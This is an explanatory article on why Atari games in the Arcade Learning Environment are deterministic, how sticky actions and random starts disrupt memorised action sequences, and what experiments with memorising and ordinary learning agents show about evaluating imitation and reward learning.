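# Deterministic Atari games, sticky actions and memorisation in tests of imitation and reward learning

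## Why an Atari game repeats itself, and what imitation and reward learning are

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is software that lets a computer program play games written for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. Marc Bellemare, Yavar Naddaf, Joel Veness and Michael Bowling introduced it in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) as a test bed for artificial intelligence, and it remains one of the most widely used. It is popular partly because professional designers made the games for people to enjoy, so no researcher could have shaped them to suit an algorithm. Most research on the ALE is about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. A smaller amount is about imitation, in which a program learns from someone else's play.

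In its original form, the ALE produced exactly the same game whenever it received the same actions. A program could therefore earn a high score by replaying a list of joystick moves that had worked once, without using the picture on the screen.

### What the ALE offers a learner

The ALE is built around Stella, an emulator that reproduces the console's hardware in software. The console had only a 1.19 MHz processor and 128 bytes of working memory, and its cartridges typically held two to four kilobytes of game code. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe and Kroening, 2021) describes the full state of a game as those 128 bytes together with some registers and timers.

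The learning program, called the agent, usually has no access to this. It receives the picture, 160 pixels wide and 210 high, from a game that runs at 60 frames a second, and it sends back an action. The joystick has nine positions, counting the centre, and each can be used with or without the fire button, which makes 18 actions, including doing nothing. In many games, some of these actions have no separate effect. Only eight make a difference in Phoenix, according to *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025). Most software libraries give the agent only the actions that matter in each game by default.

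After each action, the ALE reads the score from the game's memory and passes the change in score to the agent as its reward. The agent's result is its total reward over an episode. An episode begins when the ALE resets the emulated machine to its initial configuration and usually ends when the game is over, though some experimenters end it at the first lost life. The ALE can also save the emulator's state mid-game and restore it later, which some of the methods below rely on.

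Few agents choose a new action 60 times a second. Most use frame skip, where the emulator repeats each action for several frames before the agent chooses again. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) held each action for four frames in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced the deep Q-network (DQN). They did this because running the emulator takes far less computation than running a neural network, so the agent could play about four times as many games in the same computing time. In Space Invaders they held each action for only three frames, because the lasers blink and an agent that looked at every fourth frame never saw them. Four frames has since become the common default, which gives the agent 15 decisions a second.

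Blinking objects like the lasers were common on the 2600. Programmers often drew an object only on every other frame and relied on the slow glow of a 1970s television to fill the gaps. Most agents now receive a picture that merges the last two frames of a skip by taking the larger value at each pixel. A single picture does not show which way a ball is travelling, so frame stacking gives the network the last four merged pictures together. With the usual settings, the stack covers about a quarter of a second of play. Such a network has no clock and no memory of earlier moves, so it can follow a memorised route only by using what is on the screen to find its place.

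### Why the games repeat

The original console "had no source of entropy" (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017, *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*), meaning that nothing in the machine supplied unpredictable numbers. Programmers who wanted variety usually generated it with a linear feedback shift register, a row of bits in memory. At each step, the program computes a new bit from a few of the old ones, adds it at one end and drops a bit from the other. The resulting stream looks random, but the starting value, or seed, determines all of it, and the seed was part of the cartridge.

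Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, explain how programmers got around the fixed seed. The programmers advanced the register once per frame, including during the title screen. Players take varying amounts of time to start, so the register had reached a different value each time play began. Other games got their randomness from the player's moves. Hausknecht and Stone name two games that depended on pseudo-random numbers: Adventure, where a bat steals objects and hides them around the world, and River Raid, where the numbers make enemy movements harder to predict.

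Hobbyists who still write games for the console know the trick well. In a forum thread started by accousticguitar (2007), *do emulators nullify randomization routines*, a programmer posting as TROGDOR described a version of Hunt the Wumpus that uses it. A player who waits 600 frames before pressing the button gets a completely different maze from one who waits 601. Another member objected that a quick player, starting between a tenth and a fifth of a second after power-up, could get only about six mazes. TROGDOR answered that people usually take 5 to 20 seconds, which allows hundreds. TROGDOR had also found that holding the button down while switching the machine on gives the same first maze every time.

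A computer program also starts play at a fixed frame after the reset, even if nobody planned it that way, so the register always holds the same value when play begins. Some games, such as Breakout, wait for a button press. For these, the current documentation, *Environments*, by the Farama Foundation, which now maintains the ALE, advises users to press the button right after resetting. The program therefore lacks the varying delay that makes a human player's games differ.

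In symbols, if sₜ is the complete state of the machine at frame t and aₜ is the action, then

sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, aₜ),

where F is a fixed function with no element of chance. With s₀ the same in every episode, the list of actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on settles everything that follows, down to the last pixel and the final score. The "random" bat in Adventure is part of F. It may go somewhere else if the player moves differently, but it will go to the same place if the player moves the same way.

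Some games, however, read a hardware timer at start-up, and one member of the forum reported that this seemed to give unpredictable values on a real console. Giacobbe and Kroening point out that Stella also filled the memory with random contents at start-up, using a seed from the computer's clock. Machado and colleagues accordingly speak of "almost all games". A later version of the software removed at least one remaining source of randomness. Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes* (2026) list a September 2021 fix to the random-number set-up, with the comment "we are now fully deterministic". In practice, these sources of variation did little to prevent memorisation, since programs that replayed fixed lists of actions did very well on the older versions.

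### Playing with and without looking

A policy is whatever determines an agent's actions. An open-loop policy is a fixed list of actions, which the agent plays without looking at the screen. A closed-loop policy is a rule for choosing each action based on what the agent observes.

In Freeway, a game about getting an animal across a busy road, an open-loop policy might be "up for 40 frames, wait for 12, up for 30", and so on to the end of the game. A closed-loop policy might be "go up if the next lane is clear, otherwise wait".

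The list and the rule can do equally well as long as the traffic arrives on schedule. But if one early action fails to take effect, every later move on the list comes at the wrong moment, perhaps in front of a car, while a player following the rule waits for the next gap. Experimenters can disrupt the timing on purpose with random starts or with sticky actions, a setting in which the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action and ignores the new one.

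### Ways of learning from a demonstrator

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent starts with nearly random actions and gradually shifts towards those that lead to reward. DQN, for instance, estimates the future reward from each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally picks one at random to keep exploring. A demonstration, which is a recorded game played by a person or another program, can replace this process or speed it up.

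Behavioural cloning trains a network on a demonstration instead of the game's score. Each training example pairs a screen with the action the player took, and the network learns to predict the action from the screen. It then plays the game by acting on its own predictions.

Sometimes the recording is only a video, without the player's joystick actions. The learner then has to find suitable actions itself. It can train a second model to predict the missing actions from the changes between consecutive frames, or it can practise in the game and receive a reward whenever it reaches a scene like one in the video.

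Reinforcement learning with demonstrations trains the agent to maximise the game's own score and uses the recording to help it learn faster. The recorded moves can be stored with the agent's own attempts as experience to learn from, or the agent can start practice episodes from a state partway through the recording, so that it needs fewer moves to reach the next reward.

The last approach learns the reward itself. Researchers train a network, called a reward model, to assign a number to what happens in a game. They train it on demonstrations, on several playthroughs ranked from worst to best, or on people's comparisons between pairs of clips. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains an agent to maximise the total of these numbers instead of the score. The method is meant for tasks where nobody can write down a score. Atari games are convenient for testing it because they do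 have a score, which the experimenter hides during training and uses afterwards to measure how well the agent did.

### Montezuma's Revenge

This work often uses Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player guides a small figure through a pyramid of 24 rooms. The first reward is a key in the first room. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists the moves needed to get it: climb down a ladder, jump to a pole, jump to a raised platform, climb down another ladder, walk left, jump over an enemy and climb a third ladder. The player earns no points along the way. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that the player loses a life if the figure steps off a platform or touches the enemy, a skull. The figure must then carry the key back almost to where it started, where *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and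 Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) describes two doors that the key can open.

Trial and error does badly here because a random agent is very unlikely to hit on a long sequence of correct actions. Suppose the first reward requires one exact sequence of N actions, and the agent picks each correct action with probability p. It then completes the sequence with probability pᴺ, so it needs about 1/pᴺ attempts to do so once. With 18 equally likely actions, a sequence of five takes about 1.9 million attempts and a sequence of ten about 3.6 trillion. The real game is more forgiving, because many slightly different sequences lead to the key. Even so, *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) reports that random play earns only about one reward every half a million steps.

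Two leading early deep-learning agents, DQN and A3C, scored 0 on this game. DQN played for 200 million frames, equivalent to about 38 days of continuous play, and A3C for a similar number. Later agents did better, and Castro reports that many researchers now regard the ALE as saturated, but the early failures explain why people turned to demonstrations for it. A person can find the key in a few minutes, and a recording of that person's game contains the sequence of moves that random play almost never produces. The 2018 work on a single demonstration started each practice episode from a carefully chosen state in the recording.

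The features that make a demonstration so valuable in Montezuma's Revenge also make success there hard to interpret. *Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration* (2020) observes that successful demonstrations of the first room hardly vary, since they all have to take roughly the same route to the key and back up to the door. An agent that reaches the door may have learned that skulls kill and ladders lead somewhere, in which case it might recover if something pushed it off the path, or it may have only memorised the path. If the emulator always starts from the same state and responds to the same actions in the same way, both kinds of agent get the same score, so matching the demonstrator doesn't show which kind the agent is.

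## What replay can achieve, and what random starts and sticky actions change

### Why a list is enough when nothing varies

In a deterministic game with a single starting state, some fixed list of actions scores at least as well as any player who watches the screen. Suppose a closed-loop policy that makes no random choices plays one game, choosing a₀ after observing the opening screen, a₁ after observing the next, and so on until the game ends. Replaying the recorded actions from the same starting state produces the same game and therefore the same score.

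In a deterministic Atari game, the same start and the same actions always produce the same game. An agent can therefore replay a recorded list of actions after a reset and get the same score without looking at the screen.

Some policies do choose at random, as DQN occasionally does. Each game that such a policy plays still produces one list or another, and the policy's expected score is the average score of those lists, weighted by how often each comes up. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so at least one of the lists scores as much as the policy does on average. In the other direction, a list is itself a simple kind of policy, one that consults a clock and nothing else. If G is the total score in an episode and E[G] its expected value, then

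max over lists of G = max over closed-loop policies of E[G].

The maximum exists as long as the length of a game is limited, because with 18 actions and at most T frames there are no more than 18ᵀ lists.

The equation does not show how to find the best list, and 18ᵀ lists are too many to search. Watching the screen is useful during learning because a rule such as "keep away from the skull" applies in many places, while an entry in a list applies at only one frame. A demonstration removes much of the difficulty because it is already a good list. By the argument above, replaying it reproduces the demonstrator's score exactly, provided that the emulator, game settings and starting state are the same and each action arrives at its original frame. The last condition can fail if the joystick position in a person's recording can change on any of the 60 frames in a second, because an agent that holds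 each action for four frames cannot copy such a recording exactly.

Matching the demonstrator's score therefore doesn't show whether an agent has learned to play or is replaying the recording. In a deterministic game, an agent that makes no random choices gets the same score every time, so a hundred test episodes contain no more information than one. Beating the demonstrator doesn't show that the agent has learned to play either, because trial and error may find a better fixed sequence of actions. Machado and colleagues built an agent, the Brute, that searches for such sequences.

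### Counting the random starts

One remedy is to vary the starting state. With a no-op start, the experimenter begins each test episode with a random number of "do nothing" actions, usually between 0 and 30, before the agent takes control. A fixed list of actions can then be out of sync with the game by up to 30 actions.

But 0 to 30 no-ops give at most 31 starting states. They may give fewer: according to Machado and colleagues, initial no-ops have no effect at all in Freeway. Everything after the start is still deterministic, so each of the 31 states begins a game to which the earlier argument applies, with a best list of its own. Call these lists L₀ to L₃₀. An agent that can tell from the opening screens which start it has been dealt, and then plays the matching list without looking again, has an expected score of

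(G(L₀) + G(L₁) + … + G(L₃₀)) / 31,

where each list's score is its score from its own start. No closed-loop policy can do better.

A memoriser needs fewer than 31 lists, because waiting turns a shorter start into a longer one. The state after 12 no-ops becomes the state after 30 if the agent does nothing for another 18. An agent could therefore wait for one particular screen and begin a single list when it appears. If each no-op lasts one frame and the agent has a frame skip of four, it can only wait in steps of four frames, so it needs four lists, one for each remainder when the number of no-ops is divided by four. The wait lasts at most about half a second and cannot end the game, since the experimenter's longest start includes it.

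If the demonstrator left the joystick alone for the first 30 frames, all 31 starting states already occur in the recording. An imitation agent then only has to identify its starting state and replay the recorded actions from that point. A network that chooses actions from the screen may do this without any special mechanism, as long as the opening screens differ enough to tell apart.

Relying on a single recording is harder when there are more possible starts. Hausknecht and Stone describe an option in an older version of the ALE that drew a random number of no-ops from 0 to 499, which allows 500 starts spread over more than eight seconds. Few demonstrators wait that long before acting, so one recording would no longer cover every start. The counting argument still holds, with 500 in place of 31.

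Human starts move the agent much further from the usual opening. The experimenter picks k states from a person's game and begins each test episode from one of them. An agent that replays memorised actions then needs up to k lists of actions, and the screens may differ enough for it to recognise each start easily. If the states come from the same recording that the agent trained on, it only needs to play back the rest of that recording. Scores from human starts also need their own scale. Machado and colleagues point out that an agent can score 21 points in a full game of Pong but cannot reach 21 from a state late in the game.

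Neither kind of random start adds randomness once play begins. In Q*bert, for example, an agent can still exploit a bug with a perfectly timed series of moves. An agent that scores well from random starts therefore can't be replaying a single list of actions without looking at the screen, but it may still be choosing among a few memorised lists.

### How sticky actions work

Sticky actions introduce chance throughout the episode. Let cₜ be the action that the agent chooses for frame t and eₜ the action that the emulator executes. Then

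eₜ = cₜ with probability 1 − ς,
eₜ = eₜ₋₁ with probability ς,

with a fresh draw at every frame. If the agent chooses the action that the emulator has just executed, both lines give the same result and the draw makes no difference. Stickiness matters only when the agent changes its action.

The usual value of ς is 0.25. According to Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, this was the highest value at which human play-testers noticed no delay or loss of control. Version 0.5.0 of the ALE introduced the setting and turned it on by default, but researchers do not always use it. Farama currently registers two sets of Atari environments for use from Python. The set with names ending in "v5" has ς = 0.25 and a frame skip of four. The other, "NoFrameskip-v4", has ς = 0, and Farama calls this set the most popular.

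Suppose the agent switches from left to right and keeps pressing right. The emulator executes left for k more frames and then changes to right with probability

P(delay = k) = ςᵏ(1 − ς).

At ς = 0.25, a change of action takes effect on time 75% of the time, one frame late 18.75% of the time and two frames late 4.7% of the time. The average delay is ς/(1 − ς) = 1/3 of a frame, which is less than six milliseconds.

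The 2017 preprint by Machado and colleagues misprints this formula as (1 − ς)ᵏς, which contradicts their own definition of ς. With that formula, the change would happen on time in only 25% of cases and would be three frames late on average. The 2018 journal version has the correct formula.

The published rule is ambiguous in another way, which the journal version did not fix. In the equation, the repeated action is aₜ₋₁, and a lower-case a elsewhere stands for the action the agent chose. But in the text, Machado and colleagues refer to the previous action that the emulator executed. The two readings differ once a delay lasts more than one frame. If the emulator repeated the last choice, an agent that switched from left to right and held right could never be more than one frame late, because by the next frame its last choice would also be right. If the emulator repeats the last executed action,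 it can keep repeating left for several frames. Only this second reading gives the formula ςᵏ(1 − ς), and the Farama Foundation's ALE documentation also uses it.

Farama also maintains Gymnasium, a general library of reinforcement learning environments, which implements sticky actions separately. Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.stateful_action* stores the executed action, so repeats can follow one another there too. But the wrapper makes one random draw each time the agent acts, while the ALE makes one each frame. If an experimenter adds the wrapper to a game that already holds each action for four frames, each repeat lasts all four, so ς = 0.25 produces much stronger noise than it does inside the ALE.

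The size of the difference follows from the frame skip. Inside the ALE, the emulator makes up to four draws before the agent's next decision, and a new action can begin at any of the four frames:

| When the new action begins | Probability at ς = 0.25 |
|---|---|
| First frame | 75% |
| Second frame | 18.75% |
| Third frame | 4.69% |
| Fourth frame | 1.17% |
| Not before the next decision | 0.39% |

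The last row is 0.25⁴, or one chance in 256. On average, a new action is in force for about 3.67 of its four frames. When the Gymnasium version is applied outside the frame skip, the agent loses the whole four-frame action 25% of the time. Two experiments could therefore both report sticky actions at 0.25 but be quite different tests.

### What happens to a replayed list

Lists and closed-loop policies are no longer equivalent under sticky actions, because the same list can lead to many different games. A policy that watches the screen can respond to the game as it unfolds, while a list specifies the same moves in every game. Because a list is still a policy, the best policy is at least as good as the best list, and it may now be much better.

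How often does a replay survive untouched? Suppose a list contains n changes of action, including the first change away from doing nothing. Each change takes effect on time with probability 1 − ς, and if all the earlier ones were on time, the next has the same chance. The whole list therefore runs on time with probability

(1 − ς)ⁿ.

At ς = 0.25, this probability is 42% for three changes, 5.6% for ten and about 3 in 10¹³ for a hundred. An agent that decides 15 times a second and changes its action at every decision makes a hundred changes in under seven seconds. Exact replay of a whole Atari game is therefore practically impossible unless the game needs very few changes of action.

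Exact replay is a stricter requirement than a good score, however. Imagine a figure that must walk right for ten frames to stand under a ladder and then climb. The figure moves one step each frame. A late start makes it fall short by a few steps and a late stop carries it too far, so two equal delays cancel out. If d is the difference between the two delays, its probability is very nearly

((1 − ς)/(1 + ς)) × ς^|d|.

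The character stops in exactly the right place 60% of the time, slightly more often than both changes of action are on time (56%). If the game also lets the character climb from one step to either side, it can climb 90% of the time. Ten separate ladders of this kind require 20 changes of action. A list of actions replayed blindly makes all 20 changes on time 0.3% of the time, but with one step of tolerance it gets the character to the top of all ten ladders about 35% of the time.

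In a game without enemies or a clock, a player who looks at the screen would climb every ladder, because it can step back and try again. Moving enemies make delays more harmful to a memorised list of actions, because each delay also changes where the enemies are when the figure arrives. How much a memoriser loses therefore depends on the game as well as on n. If a list keeps part of its score under sticky actions, the reason may be that delays matter little in that game.

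Hausknecht and Stone note that repeating actions does not affect a policy that always selects the same action. Under the ALE's rule, the first press may take effect a few frames late if the previous action was to do nothing, but after that every repeat is of the intended action. If holding "up" is enough to do well in a game, a program can therefore do well without observing the screen, for any value of ς below 1.

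Sticky actions are meant to be a mild handicap for an agent that watches the screen. Machado and colleagues wanted noise that would not make the games harder for algorithms that never relied on determinism. Their example is again Q*bert, where one wrong jump can take the player off the pyramid. An agent that has jumped towards the edge can switch to doing nothing while still in the air. The switch will probably have taken effect by the time the player lands, so the jump is unlikely to repeat. A fixed list of actions can include the same switch, but only if its writer knew when the player would land.

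Although this noise is mild, the Farama Foundation warns that ς = 0.25 can lower an agent's performance and that comparisons should take the setting into account. If a human demonstrator played without sticky actions and the agent plays with them, a gap between their scores may partly reflect the noise. It is fairer to compare the demonstrator with the same agent at ς = 0.

### The action the agent cannot see

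Without sticky actions, the machine's state sₜ and the agent's next choice determine what happens next. Sticky actions add the last executed action, eₜ₋₁, to the state of the game, because the emulator may execute it again. The full state at frame t is then the pair (sₜ, eₜ₋₁), and the ALE does not report eₜ₋₁ to the agent.

The probabilities of what happens next can therefore differ even when the picture and the chosen action are the same, because they also depend on the last executed action. Suppose the agent chooses "up" at the edge of a platform. If the last executed action was "right", the figure has a 25% chance of stepping right again at the next frame, perhaps off the platform. If it was "do nothing", the figure has no such risk. An agent can often work out the last action by comparing recent pictures, since a figure that has just moved right probably received "right". It cannot do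 this when the action had no visible effect, for instance when the figure pushed against a wall.

With a frame skip of four, an agent that remembers its last chosen action almost always knows which action was last executed, because the two match by the end of the four frames at least 255 times in 256. An agent that acts on every frame knows this less reliably, since a quarter of its changes of action do not take effect at once. The usual network receives four stacked pictures and no record of its actions, so it has to infer the last executed action from the pictures. Recorded demonstrations can also contain wrong action labels, because the chosen action may differ from the executed one.

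### Timing, starting states and game content

The Farama Foundation explains sticky actions as a way to separate research on trajectory optimisation, which looks for one good sequence of moves, from research on controllers that cope with disturbances. Finding one good sequence is a reasonable goal, and a fixed list of moves is enough to meet it. Papers on imitation often make the broader claim that the agent generalises, which can mean generalising to changes in timing, starting state or game content.

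Sticky actions test robustness to timing. In *Introducing the ALE 0.6*, Bellemare describes them as punishing policies that depend on perfect reaction time. If a game needs many precise changes of action, a good score with sticky actions is strong evidence that the agent uses the screen to correct itself, but weaker evidence that it has learned how the game works. A program could store every screen of a demonstration and always play the action recorded for the closest match. If a jump came two frames late, the program would find a slightly earlier screen in the recording and continue from there. This might be enough in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, where little moves apart from the player and the skull. In a crowded game, late actions would soon produce combinations of positions that are not in the recording, and the program would have to choose a sensible action for an unfamiliar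 screen.

Coping with different starting states and coping with late actions are separate abilities. An agent with 31 lists can pass a test with no-op starts and fail at the first late action, while the screen-matching program might cope with late actions but fail in a room that the demonstrator never entered. If an agent trained from the same 31 starts used in the test, a good score shows only that it can handle those 31. To support a claim about new starts, the experimenter has to keep some starts out of training, and these should differ from the training starts by more than a few frames of waiting.

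Random starts and sticky actions add no new game content (different enemies, layouts or rules), so an agent can pass both tests in Freeway after learning when the gaps appear at one particular set of car speeds. Version 0.6 of the ALE made it possible to vary the content by giving agents access to the game modes and difficulty settings that players used to choose with the console's switches. Before then, agents had played only the easiest levels. Bellemare reports that Freeway has eight modes, with different formations and speeds of traffic, and that some modes of Space Invaders make the invaders invisible. Bellemare suggests training an agent in one mode and testing it in the others.

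Some games don't have that option. The Farama Foundation lists only one mode and one difficulty for Montezuma's Revenge, so experimenters have to modify the game, or test the agent in rooms that the demonstration left out, to find out whether an agent trained on a demonstration there has learned about ladders and skulls in general.

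## Experiments with agents built to memorise, and with ordinary learners

Researchers have tested these arguments by adding noise to Atari games and comparing how much the scores of memorisers and ordinary learners fall. The fall in ordinary learners' scores roughly measures how much harder the noise makes the game for any player.

### Two evolved players

Hausknecht and Stone made an early comparison of this kind in 2015. They took two agents from earlier work on neuroevolution, which develops neural networks by keeping the highest scorers and altering them. Memorizing-NEAT had evolved on fully deterministic games and was known to memorise sequences of actions. Randomized-NEAT had evolved on the same games, but with a random action 0.5% of the time. It coped better with noise than memorizing-NEAT, but scored lower without it.

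Neither agent learned further during the comparison. Each played all 61 games that the ALE then supported, at several levels of noise. Hausknecht and Stone converted the results to z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a score is from the average for that game. By their criterion, the ideal noise would lower memorizing-NEAT's scores without affecting randomized-NEAT's.

Hausknecht and Stone first tried beginning each game with 0 to 499 no-ops. This changed memorizing-NEAT's score in every game except Pitfall, where it scored zero either way. But it also badly hurt randomized-NEAT, and they concluded that it might be too harsh. Random actions during play disrupted memorizing-NEAT even at a rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the rate used in earlier Atari papers. They preferred random repeats of the previous action, which hurt memorizing-NEAT just as much but had very little effect on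 randomized-NEAT.

Randomized-NEAT had evolved with random actions but not with random starts. This somewhat favoured noise during play in the comparison, and may partly explain why randomized-NEAT had trouble with the no-ops. The 61 games were also evaluated only once at each setting, and the results appear as box plots across all the games, so they don't show how much any single game contributed.

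Hausknecht and Stone also saw a practical difficulty with forcing random actions or repeats on an agent. Reporting each change to the agent would complicate the ALE's interface, but leaving the changes unreported would deprive the agent of information that might matter. They thought two-player games might eventually be a better answer, since the opponent would supply the unpredictability.

### The Brute

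Machado and colleagues tested the Brute, an agent designed to exploit determinism. It stores its experience as a tree. The root is the moment after a reset, each branch is an action together with the picture and reward that followed, and each node represents one complete history of the game up to that point.

At each node, the Brute usually takes the action with the highest recorded value. When the episode ends, it works backwards along the path it has just played and updates the value of each action:

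q̂(h, a) = r + max over b of q̂(h′, b),

where h is the history so far, a the action, r the reward that followed, h′ the longer history that results and b any action available there. An action that the Brute has never tried at a node has a value of minus infinity. In a deterministic game one try is enough to learn what an action does, so q̂ is simply the most points that the Brute has ever collected after that action. The true maximum may be higher but can't be lower.

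Occasionally the Brute takes a random action instead. This usually brings it to a history it has never seen, where all the actions are tied at minus infinity, so it plays randomly until the game ends. If the total beats the old record, the Brute follows the new path from then on. Random actions become rarer at nodes it has visited often, so it gradually settles on the early part of its path and experiments mostly with the later part.

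This way of learning is crude, but in a 2015 comparison by the ALE's creators, the Brute outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. For the later paper, Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with DQN and with Sarsa(λ) + Blob-PROST, a simpler method that adds up weights for hand-designed features, such as the relative positions of coloured blobs on the screen. Each agent trained for 50 million frames, and its score was its average over the last 100 training episodes. The researchers then repeated the experiment with sticky actions at ς = 0.25.

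| Game | Brute, ς = 0 | Brute, ς = 0.25 | Sarsa, ς = 0 | Sarsa, ς = 0.25 | DQN, ς = 0 | DQN, ς = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

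Without noise, the Brute scored roughly twice as high as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, the Brute's score fell by 96% in Asterix and 90% in Space Invaders, while DQN's fell by 11% in Asterix and rose by 2% in Space Invaders.

In Freeway, by contrast, the Brute scored only 1.1 without noise, although some fixed list of actions must match or beat DQN's 32.2. The Brute had to search for such a list, whereas a demonstration would have supplied one, so its failures in deterministic games are weak evidence of what a memoriser could do with a good recording.

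The Brute's histories include the pictures, so it could respond differently to a late jump than to a punctual one, but only if it had met that same late jump before, after exactly the same earlier events. With sticky actions this almost never happens, and the Brute can't use what it learned in a nearly identical situation. Its collapse shows how badly an agent does when it can't generalise between histories at all. The experiment does not show how the less fragile screen-matching program described earlier would compare with DQN.

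Following the best result so far is also less reliable when outcomes are random, because the highest score may have come from a lucky game and the same actions may do worse next time. Lu, Weng and colleagues (2026) make this point about a different search method in *OPTS-TTPO*. Their method therefore uses the best result in deterministic environments and the average in random ones.

### The cost to Sarsa

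Machado and colleagues concluded that sticky actions substantially affected only the Brute. That is fair as a comparison between the learners, but Sarsa still lost 18% of its score in Asterix and 19% in Space Invaders. These losses are unlikely to be due to chance. Each Sarsa score is an average over 24 training runs, and the drops are about 3.9 and 7.5 times their standard errors, calculated from the published spread between runs. DQN's drop in Asterix is much less conclusive, because it is about twice its standard error and each score averages only five runs.

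Sarsa's losses may mean that the games became harder, since even a good player's actions sometimes arrive late, or that Sarsa had been getting some of its points from the exact repetition of the game. The second explanation has limits, because an agent that knew only one exact path would not have got far in the supposedly deterministic runs. Both Sarsa and DQN took a random action 1% of the time, even in those runs. With their frame skip of five, they made 12 decisions a second, so a random action came about every eight seconds.

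Whichever explanation is right, a loss of a fifth does not by itself show that an agent memorised its game. The Brute's losses in the same two games were 90% or more.

### What the 2018 revision changed

Researchers already used random starts before Machado and colleagues released their 2017 preprint. In 2015, DQN's developers tested it with no-op starts and another group introduced human starts. OpenAI's Gym, a library of test environments, added random frame skips in 2016. Machado and colleagues judged all these methods insufficient in both the preprint and the 2018 journal version. A 2016 paper that used 30 no-ops therefore followed common practice, although Hausknecht and Stone had already argued for repeating actions at random.

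Machado and colleagues had three aims for their method. The executed action should depend only on the agent's current choice and the previously executed action. The noise should not hurt algorithms that never relied on determinism. The method should be easy to add to the ALE without changing its emulator. Sarsa's results suggest that they met the second aim only approximately.

Their main objection to no-op starts and human starts was that the game remains deterministic afterwards, so "Brute-like methods still perform well". They gave no scores to support this claim, and it seems to conflict with the 2015 experiment, in which no-ops disrupted memorizing-NEAT in almost every game. But memorizing-NEAT had evolved without varied starts and could not adapt during the test. A Brute trained with varied starts could grow a separate branch of its tree for each start it could distinguish. No-ops can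 therefore fail to stop a memoriser that trains with them, even if they expose one that first encounters them in the test.

The 2015 results also conflict with the claim that initial no-ops have no effect in Freeway, perhaps because Hausknecht and Stone allowed much longer waits than the usual 30 no-ops.

Random actions prevent exact replay, and many agents already use them to explore. Machado and colleagues objected that one random move can ruin a good player's game, for example on the edge of the pyramid in Q*bert. Random frame skips, where each action lasts for a varying number of frames, do not change which action the agent chooses. However, they force every agent to use frame skip and prevent it from reacting until the current action ends. Each new action also starts immediately, so the agent still has perfect reaction time.

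They also considered letting the game run on while the agent computed its move, as happens with a robot. Ordinary delays would then vary the timing. But the results would depend on the computer's speed, and on a fast enough machine the game would become deterministic again.

Machado and colleagues proposed the new game modes and difficulty settings mainly for research on transfer, where an agent uses what it learned in one game to learn a similar one faster.

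### Paired runs of ordinary learners

Other groups have since run ordinary agents with and without sticky actions. *Dopamine* (Castro, Moitra and colleagues, 2018), which introduced a software framework of the same name, reports this comparison for DQN and for Rainbow, an agent that adds several later improvements to DQN. Sticky actions usually lowered the scores, although Rainbow seemed to do better with them in Space Invaders. Rainbow beat DQN in both conditions. The paper presents these results as learning curves without a table of numbers, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

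Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) found a much larger drop when they re-ran Rainbow under the 2018 guidelines in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* On a scale where random play scores 0% and the human world record scores 100%, Rainbow's median score across games fell from 4.20%, based on its published results, to 2.61%. This loss of 1.59 percentage points was nearly as large as Rainbow's 1.8-point advantage over DQN when both trained under the same rules.

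Sticky actions were only one of the changes. Rainbow also had to choose among all 18 actions, and training episodes no longer ended when it lost a life. The original paper had reported the best version of the agent found during training, which tends to inflate the score, while Toromanoff and colleagues averaged 100 consecutive training episodes. It would be wrong to attribute the whole drop to sticky actions, and even more wrong to treat it as a measure of how much Rainbow had memorised.

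The most useful control comes from two papers on BRIDGE, a set of test problems. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) assembled 155 deterministic environments: 67 based on Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen benchmark and 33 small grid worlds. Each lasts only 10 to 200 decisions, which made it possible to list every state and calculate the best achievable score exactly. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) then made a sticky version of each environment.

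Both papers include an algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP), which learns a fixed list of actions. To choose the next entry in the list, GORP plays the entries it already has, tries each possible next action (or short sequence of actions), and finishes the episode with random moves. It repeats this many times and adds the action or sequence with the highest average score. This simple method can work because, in about two-thirds of the deterministic environments, the action that is best when followed by random play is also the best action for a perfect player.

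| Algorithm | Deterministic environments solved (of 155) | Sticky environments solved (of 155) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 95 | 96 |
| DQN | 117 | 76 |
| GORP | at least 78 | 26 |

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used algorithm that adjusts the agent's policy directly. The table gives GORP's deterministic result as a minimum because Laidlaw and colleagues reported only that GORP found an optimal policy faster than DQN in more than half of the environments.

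An agent counted as solving an environment if it reached the best possible score within five million steps. For the sticky versions, Laidlaw and colleagues recalculated that score with the noise included. Ordinary comparisons of Atari scores lack this correction, so a drop may only mean that the noise lowered the best possible score. PPO did equally well in both versions, but DQN solved 35% fewer environments with sticky actions, so sticky actions make learning harder for some algorithms but not all.

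The noise in BRIDGE was probably harsher than the ALE's, because the software made one random draw per decision on whether to repeat the previous action, as Gymnasium's wrapper does. The two papers also tuned their algorithms slightly differently, and the totals combine Atari with the other environments. DQN's 35% is therefore a poor estimate of how much it would lose in a normal Atari game.

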